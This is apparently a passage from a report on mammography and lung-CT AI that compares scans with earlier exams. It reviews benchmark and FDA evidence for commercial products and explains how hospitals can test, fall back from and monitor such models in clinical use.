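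Thrun and colleagues' benchmark, BCRBench, shows why training effort matters. It uses the same preparation and tests for single-exam and longitudinal breast cancer models. On the EMBED collection, the single-exam model Mirai had a C-index of 0.598 with its original encoder and 0.691 after the researchers trained the encoder further on the new data. The best longitudinal model reached 0.814, a lead of 0.22 over the original Mirai but only 0.12 over the further-trained version. Mirai's scores are uncertain by about 0.1 either way, so the exact share of the lead due to training is unclear.

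Even the smaller lead does not measure the value of priors alone, because the longitudinal model, LMV-Net, also combines the two mammographic views differently. A closer comparison is between LMV-Net, which uses one prior, and its successor FlexLMV-Net, which uses up to three. LMV-Net had a C-index of 0.814 on EMBED and 0.744 on CSAW-CC, while FlexLMV-Net had 0.812 and 0.771. More history made no difference on EMBED and may have helped a little on CSAW-CC, although FlexLMV-Net also combines priors differently.

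### How often studies meet these conditions

Mussa and colleagues reviewed 102 imaging studies, about 48% of which compared a longitudinal model with a single-exam one. The longitudinal model did better in all of these comparison studies. This is suspicious because, even if earlier scans usually help, chance should produce a few studies with no gain. Weak single-exam models or unpublished failures could explain the pattern. The studies also reported the size and statistical significance of the gains inconsistently, and only 24% of all 102 studies tested their models on external data.

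Studies of health records make the comparison less often, in only seven of the 35 that Moglia and colleagues reviewed. Fifteen of the 35 used a case-control design. Among the 20 that aimed to detect cancer, nine always used data right up to the diagnosis, and another three did so in some tests but used earlier cutoffs in others. Fourteen did not say how long they had followed the comparison patients to check that those patients stayed free of cancer, and four did not follow them at all.

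Moglia and colleagues recommend that every detection study state how much history the model uses, how long before diagnosis the data stop, and how long the researchers followed people without cancer. They also point researchers to TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for prediction models that covers who was eligible, when researchers measured each input and how they handled missing data. PROBAST, the tool the reviewers used to judge the risk of bias, includes a check on whether every input would be available when a doctor uses the model. Neither requires researchers to test the model with and without earlier scans and test results, so a well-reported study may not show how much those earlier results help.

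## Which products already use earlier scans, and what did regulators see?

In the United States, at least four companies offer mammography AI that uses earlier scans. The clearest public figures show a small gain from using them, with the AUC of two products rising by 0.004 to 0.006 and one of those products flagging 4 to 8 percentage points more cancers at a strict threshold. A test of a third product found no gain, and two others have no published figure for the effect of using earlier scans.

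The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must clear such software before a company can sell it in the US. The FDA then publishes the company's own summary of the evidence, so the accuracy figures below come from the companies.

### What the prior changes

| Product (company) | US clearance | What the prior changes | Priors used |
|---|---|---|---|
| MammoScreen 3 (Therapixel) | August 2024 | The suspicion score | One, 6 to 60 months old |
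| ProFound Detection 4.0 (iCAD) | November 2024 | The scores for the exam and for each finding | One |
| Transpara 2.1 (ScreenPoint Medical) | November 2024 | The assessment of suspicious regions | Up to three, over six years |
| Lunit INSIGHT DBT 1.2 (Lunit) | Reported in April 2026 | Apparently only the display | Up to two |
| Saige-Dx, apparently sold as Mammo Dx (DeepHealth) | June 2026 | The marks on the image | At least one 3D exam |

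Therapixel, the company behind the LongiMam images, announced a version of MammoScreen that uses priors in May 2022. According to Imaging Technology News' *For the first time, an AI-based decision support software for breast cancer* (2022), a stable lesion may receive a lower score and a growing one a higher score. The company claimed that this version could detect 30% of cancers without any false positives. It gave no figure for the same software without priors, so the claim does not show whether using priors improved detection.

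Transpara also adjusts its assessment of suspicious regions after comparing them with earlier exams. AuntMinnie's *FDA clears latest version of Transpara breast AI software* reports that ScreenPoint called this the first function of its kind on the market. But the FDA had already cleared MammoScreen 3 and ProFound 4.0, which both use earlier exams. ProFound uses an earlier exam when scoring both the current exam and individual lesions (Imaging Technology News, 2024).

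DeepHealth's Saige-Dx uses earlier scans to change the marks it draws. According to the FDA summary, it leaves out some boxes it would otherwise have drawn around harmless spots, and it highlights a box if it finds a matching spot on the earlier scan. The radiologist still has to judge whether a matched spot has changed.

Axente (2026), in *DeepHealth Expands Breast Suite with New FDA-Cleared AI Capabilities*, writes that the company will sell "ProFound Pro with prior exam integration" as Mammo Dx. The FDA summary uses neither name, but its date and the function it describes match the announcement.

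Lunit's software seems to leave the comparison to the radiologist. The FDA summary lists comparison as an auxiliary function for reviewing changes over several years and mentions no effect on the score. AuntMinnie's *Lunit gets FDA nod for next-gen 3D mammography AI algorithm* (2026) reports that the software provides AI findings for the current exam and up to two earlier ones. If the software analyses each exam separately, the radiologist is following a single-exam model's results over time.

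Lung CT software that tracks nodules usually produces a measurement rather than a revised cancer score. Veye Lung Nodules, for example, matches a nodule on two scans and calculates its growth. A radiologist can check the match and the nodule outlines on the images, which is harder to do with a score that already incorporates the earlier scan. The software can still match the wrong nodules or measure them inaccurately.

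### Results with and without priors

ScreenPoint published the most detailed comparison, in the FDA (2024) summary for Transpara 2.1. It tested the software on 5,724 exams, 643 of them with biopsy-proven cancer, with the function that uses prior exams turned on and off. A detection counted only if Transpara located the cancer correctly in at least one view.

| | 2D mammograms | 3D mammograms |
|---|---|---|
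| Exams with cancer | 471 | 172 |
| Exams without cancer | 3,795 | 1,286 |
| AUC without → with priors | 0.954 → 0.958 | 0.935 → 0.941 |
| Sensitivity at 70% specificity | 95.7% → 95.7% | 94.6% → 94.6% |
| Sensitivity at 80% specificity | 94.5% → 95.4% | 91.0% → 91.0% |
| Sensitivity at 97% specificity | 78.9% → 82.7% | 67.1% → 74.9% |

Adding earlier scans made almost no difference at the lenient thresholds, where Transpara already flagged nearly all the cancers. At the strict threshold, it flagged about 18 more of the 471 cancers on 2D images and 13 more of the 172 on 3D images. If 60 of 10,000 screened women had cancer and these results carried over, Transpara would flag about two more cancers with 2D mammography or five more with 3D. The radiologist might have found some of them anyway.

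ScreenPoint concludes that Transpara performs better with priors than without. That is plausible, and the AUC understates the gain at the strict threshold. However, the summary includes no significance test for the difference, and the separate confidence intervals overlap. For 3D images at the strict threshold, the intervals are 59.9% to 74.2% without priors and 68.3% to 81.4% with them. Both results come from the same exams, so a paired test could be more precise.

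For ProFound 4.0, the benefit was fewer false alarms. The FDA summary covers 952 American 3D exams, 251 with cancer and 701 without.

| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProFound 3.0, no priors | 87.3% | 52.8% | 0.823 |
| ProFound 4.0, no priors | 90.0% | 58.6% | 0.871 |
| ProFound 4.0, with priors | 90.0% | 62.1% | 0.875 |

With earlier scans, the new version wrongly flagged about 24 fewer of the 701 women without cancer and did not miss any additional cancers. It still flagged 38% of the women without cancer, but these flags were prompts for a radiologist to consider, not recalls.

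iCAD's formal test compared the new version with priors against the old version without them. Specificity rose by 9.3 percentage points between the two, but 5.9 of those points came from the new network and only 3.4 from the priors. Also, the software processes priors "when they are available", and iCAD did not state how many of the 952 women had one. If many had none, the gain for women with a prior would be larger than 3.4 points.

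Therapixel tested MammoScreen 3 on 7,544 exams from three American centres. It reported results with and without an earlier exam, and they show a trade-off. The FDA (2024) summary uses "synthetic 2D" to mean a flat image that software computes from the 3D exam.

| Current images | Prior | Cancers | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D and ordinary 2D | None | 807 | 0.927 | 94.1% | 65.9% |
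| 3D and ordinary 2D | Ordinary 2D | 630 | 0.932 | 91.4% | 76.7% |
| 3D and synthetic 2D | None | 158 | 0.902 | 89.3% | 68.9% |
| 3D and synthetic 2D | 3D and synthetic 2D | 65 | 0.890 | 81.7% | 77.0% |

With a prior exam, specificity is 8 to 11 points higher, sensitivity is 3 to 8 points lower, and the AUC barely differs. As with human readers, this looks largely like a higher threshold for flagging a case. Many exams appear to be in more than one group, but the groups are not made up of the same women, so some of the differences may come from the cases.

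Therapixel also ran a reader study in which 23 radiologists read 240 exams of women who also had an earlier exam. Their average AUC rose from 0.797 without MammoScreen to 0.871 with it. This increase reflects the whole product. Measuring the benefit of comparing with earlier exams would require a third reading, using MammoScreen with that comparison switched off.

A later test of MammoScreen found no benefit from a prior exam. MammoScreen 5, which the FDA cleared in June 2026, accepts more combinations of 2D and 3D exams. According to the FDA (2026) summary, the software's AUC on current 2D exams was 0.864 with a 3D prior and 0.869 with no prior. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.013 to 0.004, barely includes a gain as large as Transpara's. The finding-level AUC, which also takes location into account, was 0.803 with the prior and 0.807 without.

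The summary's account of this test has two problems. Results for 3D exams appear under the heading for 2D exams with 2D priors, so the summary gives no figure for that common pairing. The stated criterion for success is a "positive lower bound" for the difference in accuracy, which −0.013 does not meet. Therapixel probably meant that the loss had to stay within a permitted margin, as is usual in such tests, but the summary does not state the margin.

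DeepHealth's test included 684 women with both a current and a prior 3D exam. It was designed to show that AUC, sensitivity and specificity were "non-inferior" with priors, meaning not worse by more than a margin chosen in advance. A product can therefore pass with no gain, or even with a small loss. The software passed, but the summary doesn't give accuracy figures, the margin or the number of cancers.

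AuntMinnie's *DeepHealth gets FDA nod for two mammography AI tools* describes better detection and fewer recalls as DeepHealth's goal. Hall (2026), in *Mammography News*, reports the company's stronger claim that the tool makes both possible. The public summary neither confirms nor contradicts this claim.

Lunit's test on 3,277 exams gave an overall AUC of 0.939 but no separate result for the comparison function. If the function only displays earlier findings, a test of the software alone could not measure its value. Measuring it would require radiologists to read the same cases with and without the display.

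### Which priors the software accepts

A hospital may have a woman's earlier images but be unable to use them for comparison. Transpara can analyse a single 2D exam from Hologic, GE, Philips, Siemens or Fujifilm machines, but its comparison function supports fewer of them.

| Current exam | Priors that Transpara 2.1 accepts |
|---|---|
| Siemens 2D | Siemens 2D, Hologic 2D |
| GE 2D | GE 2D, Hologic 2D |
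| Hologic 2D | Hologic 2D, Siemens 2D, GE 2D |
| Hologic 3D with synthetic 2D | The same type, Hologic 2D |

If a clinic replaces a Philips machine with a Siemens one, Transpara cannot use the Philips images as priors. This removes the benefit of comparison for one or more screening rounds, but it also avoids spurious changes caused by the switch.

The evidence is stronger for some accepted combinations than for others. ScreenPoint's test set included 1,053 2D exams with a prior from another manufacturer, 110 of them with cancer. It also included 533 3D exams with an ordinary 2D prior, but only 14 of those women had cancer. Timberg and colleagues' reader study raised doubts about this second combination, so it deserves a larger test. ScreenPoint reports that no subgroup deviated from the overall result, but does not publish the subgroup figures.

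It also tested priors of different ages. Exams with a prior 0.9 to 1.5 years old included 421 cancers, and those with a prior 1.5 to 6 years old included 222. It used another 1,526 exams to compare one prior with several. That comparison could show whether a longer history helps, but its results are not public either.

MammoScreen 3 accepts a 2D prior if the current exam includes both 3D and ordinary 2D images. If the current exam includes 3D images and a synthetic image, it accepts a prior of the same type. It does not use any prior if the current exam is only 2D. ProFound 4.0 initially worked only with Hologic 3D machines. DeepHealth tested Saige-Dx's use of priors only on Hologic and GE images, although the same version can also read current exams from Siemens machines.

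### How US clearance works

All of these products reached the market through a 510(k) notification, in which the company compares its product with a "predicate", a similar device already legally on the market. The FDA clears the new product if it has the same intended use as the predicate and is "substantially equivalent" to it. New technology is acceptable if it raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness and the evidence shows that the product is as safe and effective as the predicate.

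The predicate is often the company's own previous version. For Transpara 2.1, ScreenPoint used version 1.7.2, which did not compare mammograms with earlier ones. The FDA accepted the new function as a technical difference because the software was still intended to help a physician read a screening mammogram.

This type of software must also meet special rules, which Innolitics' *MammoScreen® (4)* reproduces. The company must test the software alone, including how accurately it locates findings, and show that physicians perform better with it. The test cases must represent the intended patients and equipment. The instructions must list compatible machines and describe when the software may fail.

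These rules apply to the product as a whole. They do not specifically require a company to show that each new input improves accuracy, to publish results with and without earlier scans, or to run a trial that counts cancers and recalls in ordinary screening. Some companies compared results with and without earlier scans anyway, so the public evidence is uneven.

Evidence from one version can also support a later one. Therapixel did no new clinical study for MammoScreen 5 and relied on the reader study of version 3. The algorithm had not changed since version 4, so the company tested only the newly accepted types of image. The main accuracy test for version 4 had compared it with MammoScreen 2, which did not use earlier scans. That test gave no separate result for the function that uses earlier scans.

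### Updates after clearance

A change to cleared software normally needs a new 510(k) if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A company can make specific changes without a new 510(k) if the FDA has approved a predetermined change control plan, which sets out what the company will change, how it will test the change and what result is good enough.

The plan for ProFound 4.0 allows iCAD to add support for 3D machines from GE and Siemens and another Hologic model. The company must train and then lock the algorithm before release, test it separately on each type of machine and give users the results. The system must be statistically non-inferior to a baseline.

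MammoScreen 4 has a similar plan, and Innolitics' copy of the summary includes the margins. For a 3D exam with an ordinary 2D image and a 2D prior, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in AUC must be no lower than −0.02. For a 3D exam with a synthetic image and a prior of the same type, the limit is −0.05.

These margins are large compared with the measured benefit of priors. Suppose the AUC with priors is 0.890 on Hologic machines and 0.860 on a new manufacturer's, with a confidence interval of 0.015 either side of the difference. The lower end of the interval is then −0.045, which meets the −0.05 limit, even though the loss of 0.03 is five times Transpara's best gain from priors. The margin is probably wide because Therapixel had few exams of this type, but it means an update can be approved even if it loses the benefit of comparison.

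Transpara has no such plan. The FDA cleared version 2.1.0 again on August 14, 2026, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database.

### European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis in class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it before sale. The manufacturer must provide clinical evidence, monitor the product in use and report serious incidents. Some products can stay on the market under older rules until the end of 2028, unless the manufacturer significantly changes their design or purpose. A new function that alters cancer scores would probably count as such a change.

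For medical AI that a notified body must assess, the EU's AI Act adds requirements on training data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. As passed in 2024, the act applies these requirements to medical devices from August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until August 2028. Like the American system, the act allows for changes that the manufacturer has planned and documented in advance.

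Neither law specifically requires testing a product both with and without earlier scans. The EU requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and the highest-risk devices, so mammography software is usually exempt. American summaries are therefore often the best public source, even for products that European hospitals use.

### Evidence from ordinary screening

None of the US clearance summaries for these products includes a prospective study of the feature that uses earlier scans, in which researchers plan the comparison first and then follow women through screening. The results come from stored exams, and most measure how the software performs without a radiologist. They cannot show whether the software's use of earlier scans helps a radiologist who has already looked at those scans.

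Large studies of AI-supported mammography do not fill this gap if the software used only the current exam. For instance, a trial of Transpara 1.7 provides no evidence about a function that ScreenPoint added in version 2.1. DeepHealth cites a study of more than 500,000 patients, listed by Imaging Technology News (2025), but presented the study before the FDA had cleared its function for using earlier exams. Direct evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigned women to the same software with the use of earlier exams turned on or off, and compared cancers found, cancers missed and recalls.

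## How can a hospital test and monitor such a model?

A hospital can test a longitudinal model on archived cases by altering the prior and checking that the result changes as it should. These tests can reveal that a model ignores the prior or relies on it too heavily. They are much less useful for showing whether priors help the model miss fewer cancers, because a single hospital sees few cancers on which the model gives different results with and without them. After installation, staff therefore need to track recall rates and scores separately for exams with and without a prior.

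### Tests on archived cases

The hospital needs a few hundred old exams, each with a known outcome and at least one prior, that include cancers, benign findings and healthy people. Staff run the longitudinal model on these exams with their real priors, and the single-exam version on the same exams without priors. They then alter only the prior and run the longitudinal model again. The supplier may have to help, because some products choose the prior automatically. Some of the altered files contain false dates or another patient's images, so staff must keep them out of the clinical archive.

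| Test | Expected result | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the prior | Accuracy close to the single-exam version's | The model is unsafe for people without priors |
| Replace the prior with a copy of the current exam | No reported change; obvious cancers still score high | A lack of change outweighs a suspicious appearance |
| Reverse the order | Growth becomes shrinkage | The model ignores which exam came first |
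| Supply another patient's prior | The software rejects it, or accuracy drops to about the single-exam level | A misfiled image could cause harm, or the gain does not come from comparison |
| Supply a prior from a different scanner | Healthy people's scores barely change | The model mistakes the new scanner for disease |
| Use an older prior | Similar scores and a similar growth rate | The model handles the time between exams badly |

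If removing the prior changes no patient's score, the software probably never used it, perhaps because it could not read the file. Staff should check this first, because the other tests are meaningless if the software is not using the prior.

A hospital can test the model by giving it a copy of the current exam as the earlier scan, with the date changed to, for example, a year before. Any change the model reports is an error, because the two images are identical. The score of a harmless-looking spot may reasonably fall, but a large, spiky mass should remain suspicious even if it looks the same as last year. The test imitates a cancer that has not grown, or one that everyone overlooked at the last visit. Real pairs of scans are never identical, so the score will probably drop more in this test than in the clinic.

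To reverse the order, staff must swap the dates as well as the images, because the software may sort exams by date. The correct result is easy to calculate for a program that measures nodules. If a nodule grows from 8 to 10 mm in diameter, its volume increases by 95%, so the reversed pair should show a 49% decrease. A cancer score is harder to interpret because the older image, now treated as the current one, may show less of the tumour. Staff can run the single-exam version of the model on the older image to see how much of the drop in score comes from this difference. Patel and Liu also used this control when they swapped brain MRI exams.

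Staff run the test with another patient's prior in two stages. First, they leave the other patient's name and number in the file, and the software should reject it. Then they change those details to match the current patient's, using a prior from someone of similar age and breast density, taken on the same type of machine. If the model does as well with this prior as with the right one, its advantage does not come from comparing the patient's own images. If it does much worse than the single-exam version, one misfiled image could be dangerous.

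To test the effect of a different scanner, staff can find patients with two priors, one from each machine, and run the model with each. This works better than editing a file, which cannot convincingly reproduce a different scanner. The prior from the old machine will usually be older too, so staff should compare the result with the older-prior test in patients whose scanner did not change.

An older prior may raise the score of a slow-growing cancer, which is a benefit, not a failure. Staff can also change only the scan date. If the recorded gap between scans grows from one year to three, a nodule's calculated doubling time should triple.

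In every test, staff should count how many cases cross the recall threshold in each direction. An average score can stay the same while some patients' scores rise and others fall.

For lung CT, the German position paper by Hahn and colleagues proposes a shared reference dataset of real screening cases and artificial nodules, with repeated testing as the software changes. The paper includes examples of simulated nodules of exactly known size placed in normal scans. A hospital could place an 8 mm nodule in the earlier scan and a 10 mm one in the later scan, then compare the growth the model measures with the known 2 mm increase. This test would not show whether the model can tell a cancer from a scar.

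### Four cancers gained and three lost

Suppose a hospital runs both versions on 10,000 archived exams, 60 of them with cancer. The single-exam version finds 55 cancers with 900 false alarms, and the longitudinal version finds 56 with 700. Although the longitudinal version finds one more cancer in total, it misses some that the single-exam version finds.

| | Longitudinal version finds it | Longitudinal version misses it |
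|---|---|---|
| Single-exam version finds it | 52 | 3 |
| Single-exam version misses it | 4 | 1 |

With the prior added, the model found four cancers it had missed without it, and missed three it had found. Those three are negative flips, and the hospital needs to review each one because the remedy depends on the cause. If the prior belonged to another patient, the hospital has to fix its archive. If the cancer was already visible on the prior, or grew too slowly to look different, the model may be treating a lack of change as stronger evidence against cancer than it is. If all three priors came from an old scanner, the hospital could stop using priors from that scanner, but it should test the new rule on different cases.

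The lost cancers may also be more dangerous than the gained ones. Larsen and colleagues compared two versions of Transpara and found that the newer one raised some cancers found at screening to the highest score (gained) and moved others out of it (lost). Of the invasive cancers with a recorded grade, 6 of the 10 lost were grade 3, the most aggressive, compared with 9 of the 45 gained. These numbers are small, and the study compared whole software versions, not results with and without earlier scans.

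The same study shows that similar totals can hide such swaps. Of 200 cancers diagnosed between screening visits, the older version gave 90 the highest score and the newer version gave 89. However, the newer version's 89 included 23 cancers that the older version had scored lower, and left out 24 that the older version had given the highest score. Both radiologists had judged the mammogram normal in 20 of those 24 cases, so a radiologist would probably not have made up for the loss.

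In the invented example, the seven cancers do not show which version is safer. If the versions were equally good, each cancer would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. A four-to-three split is the most even possible. A split at least as uneven as six to one, in either direction, would happen by chance one time in eight, and only seven to nothing would be statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about four fewer cancers found to six more.

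The hospital would need many more cases for a reliable comparison. If the true ratio were four cancers gained for every three lost, a study would need about 380 cancers on which the versions disagree to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At seven such cancers per 10,000 exams, that would take roughly 550,000 exams.

The longitudinal version caused 200 fewer false alarms. Chance would explain a difference of only about 80, even if the two versions had flagged entirely different healthy women. The hospital can be confident that the longitudinal version causes fewer false alarms, but not that it finds at least as many cancers. It could lower that version's threshold to find more cancers, accepting some of the 200 false alarms it would otherwise avoid.

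### Choosing a prior, or none

A cautious hospital would accept only priors of the types and ages that the supplier has tested, and would ask for separate results for each combination of machines. It should decide in advance which prior to use when there are several, and what to do when the patient has had surgery or radiotherapy since the prior. If staff choose after seeing the score, they may pick the result they prefer.

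If there is no prior exam, the safest option is usually a version of the model that reads a single exam and has its own tested threshold. The screen should show which priors the model used, or that it used none, so that a radiologist does not take a low score as evidence that nothing has changed.

Showing radiologists the scores with and without the prior helps them spot comparisons to check, such as when adding the prior lowers a score from 8 to 3. But a cautious radiologist may recall anyone with a high score from either version. In the invented example, this would find 59 of the 60 cancers but cause between 900 and 1,600 false alarms, depending on how many the versions share, so the benefit of fewer false alarms would disappear. A reasonable compromise is to show the second score only when the two fall on opposite sides of the recall threshold.

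The hospital also needs rules for falling back to the current exam alone. Sensible reasons include:

- a name, number or date that does not match
- an untested combination of scanners
- a failed alignment
- a recent scanner change that the hospital has not yet checked

In breast screening, falling back to the current scan alone may reduce accuracy only slightly. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study in which Moshina and colleagues ran a commercial model on 30,724 3D mammograms. The AUC for cancers found at screening or between visits was 0.93, and including earlier scans did not change it significantly (p = 0.13). The number of false alarms at a particular threshold could still differ. The loss of accuracy could be larger for lung nodules that look suspicious on the current scan, and a radiologist would need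 to compare the scans without the model's help.

Sometimes the hospital should not use the AI at all. Blum and colleagues set a separate threshold for each mammography machine, but the model they tested still found only 77% of the cancers on Philips images, compared with 88% on Siemens and 90% on GE. They suggest that some machines may be unsuitable for the software. Google's study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, notes that British clinics would still need a human second reader for exams the AI cannot process.

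### Missing, misdated and misfiled priors

Old scans from another hospital may arrive after the model has produced its score. If they arrive before the final decision, staff can run the model again, but the record should keep both scores and the time of each. Otherwise an auditor cannot tell which score the radiologist saw.

Imported scans and digitised films may carry the import date instead of the exam date. If a three-year gap between scans appears as one year, a nodule's calculated doubling time drops to a third of the correct value, so slow growth looks dangerously fast. Staff can catch some of these errors by comparing the dates in the image file and the written report.

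Estimates of identity and filing errors vary widely. *Patient Re-Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning in Trunk Computed Tomography Images* cites a hospital where 0.075% of X-ray cases were misfiled, and another study that estimated near misses involving the wrong patient at 0.002%. *Improving Patient Safety in the X-ray Inspection Process* cites 67 error reports from 1,717,713 exams at two large American hospitals, or 4 per 100,000. Error reports include only the errors that someone noticed. For a clinic that uses 10,000 earlier scans a year, these rates would mean between one error every five years and seven or eight a year.

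Software can check whether two images show the same patient. The first of those papers develops such a check for CT scans from different manufacturers' machines, and *Patient Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning for Preventing Human Errors* does so for follow-up chest X-rays. This check could run before the cancer model receives the earlier image. It would need separate testing on mammograms and on patients whose bodies have changed because of surgery.

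### Unequal access to priors

People who move often, cannot afford regular screening or have recently arrived in a country are less likely to have usable earlier scans. *Barriers to Mammography Screening among Black Women at a Community Health Center* reviewed the records of 392 underserved women at one centre in Florida, most of them Black or Hispanic. Only 123, or 31%, had a mammogram on record from the previous two years. Some of the others may have had one elsewhere, but the centre would have had to obtain those images before its software could use them.

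A longitudinal model can widen a gap between groups even if it leaves nobody worse off. Suppose it wrongly flags 7% of healthy women who have an earlier scan and 9% of those who don't. In a group where 80% have earlier scans, 74 of every 1,000 healthy women get a false alarm. In a group where only 30% have them, 84 do. A hospital that looked only at the average false-alarm rate would see an improvement and miss the difference between groups.

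Missing priors also affect human readers. In the review by Akwo and colleagues, five of the six studies that examined recall rates found lower rates when priors were available. The results of Google's model at first screens suggest that a good single-exam model could narrow the gap. A hospital choosing between products should therefore also compare their results without priors, and work to obtain old images for the groups that most often lack them.

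Hospitals will still find it hard to measure whether a model is equally accurate for every group of patients. The Google study estimates that measuring sensitivity to within 5 percentage points requires 150 to 200 cancers found at screening in each group, which means about 10,000 to 15,000 exams per group. If a group makes up a tenth of the women screened, the programme would need 100,000 to 150,000 exams in total.

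### How radiologists respond to wrong advice

A radiologist can overrule a wrong result, but experiments show that many don't. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

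| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop was large even among the most experienced readers. But the researchers had invented the suggestions, and the readers' mistakes could not harm a patient.

Other studies found smaller effects. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in 20 brain scans. When the AI marked a harmless spot, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without the AI. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, which tested people reading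 X-rays, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, with a drop of 9.6 points among students.

Radiologists can also trust a model too little. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, warns that some people reject an algorithm's advice when they should consider it. If a model often reports false changes, radiologists could learn to ignore it when it reports a real one.

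In these experiments, the AI suggested a category, marked a spot or gave a verdict on a single exam. No published study seems to have tested what happens when an AI wrongly describes a lesion as new or unchanged. The effect could be weaker than in these experiments, because the radiologist can open the prior exam and check, or stronger, because a radiologist who sees an "unchanged" label has a reason to stop looking.

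A hospital could adapt an existing experiment to test whether wrong AI statements about change mislead radiologists. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once without AI and three times with invented AI results. Twelve of the results were wrong: eight false alarms and four missed abnormalities. The researchers also varied whether the radiologists believed the hospital would keep the AI result. A new version could use pairs of scans and label some real changes "stable" and some stable findings "new". Until someone runs it, a sensible precaution is for the software to show the matched spot on both scans next to any statement about change.

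### Monitoring in use

In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists describes an audit that starts in shadow mode, in which the AI runs but clinicians do not see its results. The hospital can then repeat the audit in live use. The College also suggests tracking how often the AI and the radiologist disagree. In its example, a rise in disagreement about collapsed lungs from 3% to 8% over two audits prompts a closer review.

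The recall rate is the quickest warning sign, because follow-up for missed cancers takes years. In the live trial of Google's model, the researchers reviewed recall rates after about two weeks and raised the thresholds, aiming to keep the AI's rate within 2 percentage points of the first human reader's. The AI's rate was then 6.7% at one service, exactly 2 points above the reader's, but still 10% at the other, more than 5 points above. Rates also varied considerably from week to week, so a lasting shift was hard to recognise.

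An overall recall rate can also hide the cause of a problem. In this invented example, two different faults produce the same total.

| | Exams with a prior used | Recall rate with a prior | Recall rate without | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal month | 80% | 7% | 9% | 7.4% |
| Link to the old archive fails | 40% | 7% | 9% | 8.2% |
| New scanner causes spurious changes | 80% | 8% | 9% | 8.2% |

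In the second row, the model works as before but receives fewer priors, so the hospital needs to repair the link. In the third row, the hospital should stop using priors from the old scanner until it has tested a new threshold. The hospital can tell these two situations apart by separating the results where the model used a prior from those where it did not.

Small shifts require patience. If the model uses priors in 2,000 exams a month and normally recalls 7%, chance alone will move the monthly rate between about 5.9% and 8.1%. A cumulative sum chart adds up small excesses that would look unremarkable month by month:

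new total = old total + this month's rate − expected rate − allowance

If the total falls below zero, it restarts at zero. With an expected rate of 7% and an allowance of 0.5 points, monthly rates of 7.9%, 8.1%, 8.0% and 8.1% give totals of 0.4, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.1. If the alarm limit is 2, the fourth month triggers a review. A lower limit would detect a change sooner but cause more false alarms. Sahiner (2024) studied this trade-off for mammography AI, using simulations and artificially filtered images.

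The distribution of a model's scores can show a shift that the recall rate doesn't. Aguilar, Pacilè and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening*, compared the scores at four American centres with a reference distribution. The correlations ranged from 0.975 to 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers, all from Therapixel, suggest using a low correlation as an alert. But the overall correlation may barely change if the model goes wrong only on exams with a certain type of prior, so the hospital should compare those exams separately.

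After a scanner upgrade, the hospital may need a new threshold before it has enough cancer cases to set one. De Vries and colleagues report in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* that the Scottish service whose recalls tripled had to give the supplier 35 additional cancer cases from after the upgrade. The threshold then rose from 0.27 to 0.43 on the model's scale of 0 to 1. Setting a threshold is harder for a longitudinal model. A threshold set in the first screening round after the upgrade may be wrong in the next, because most pairs in the first round combine an image from before the upgrade with one from after it, and most pairs in the next round do not.

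When the AI is updated, the hospital should run the old and new versions on the same archived cases. The Royal College of Radiologists describes an update to a program that measures lung nodules. The two versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients their size measurements differed enough to change the follow-up. In Britain, an existing set of test cases for mammogram readers can also be used to compare versions. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* compared two versions of Lunit's software on 600 of these cases and found AUCs of 0.93 and 0.94, a difference that was not statistically significant. For a longitudinal model, such a set is useful only if it includes the patients' earlier scans.

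A falling recall rate deserves as much attention as a rising one. It may mean fewer false alarms, or it may mean the model is missing cancers because they look unchanged. Staff can review a sample of exams in which the prior exam lowered the score below the recall threshold, and later check whether any of those patients developed cancer. If they find a problem, they can use only the single-exam version while they investigate.
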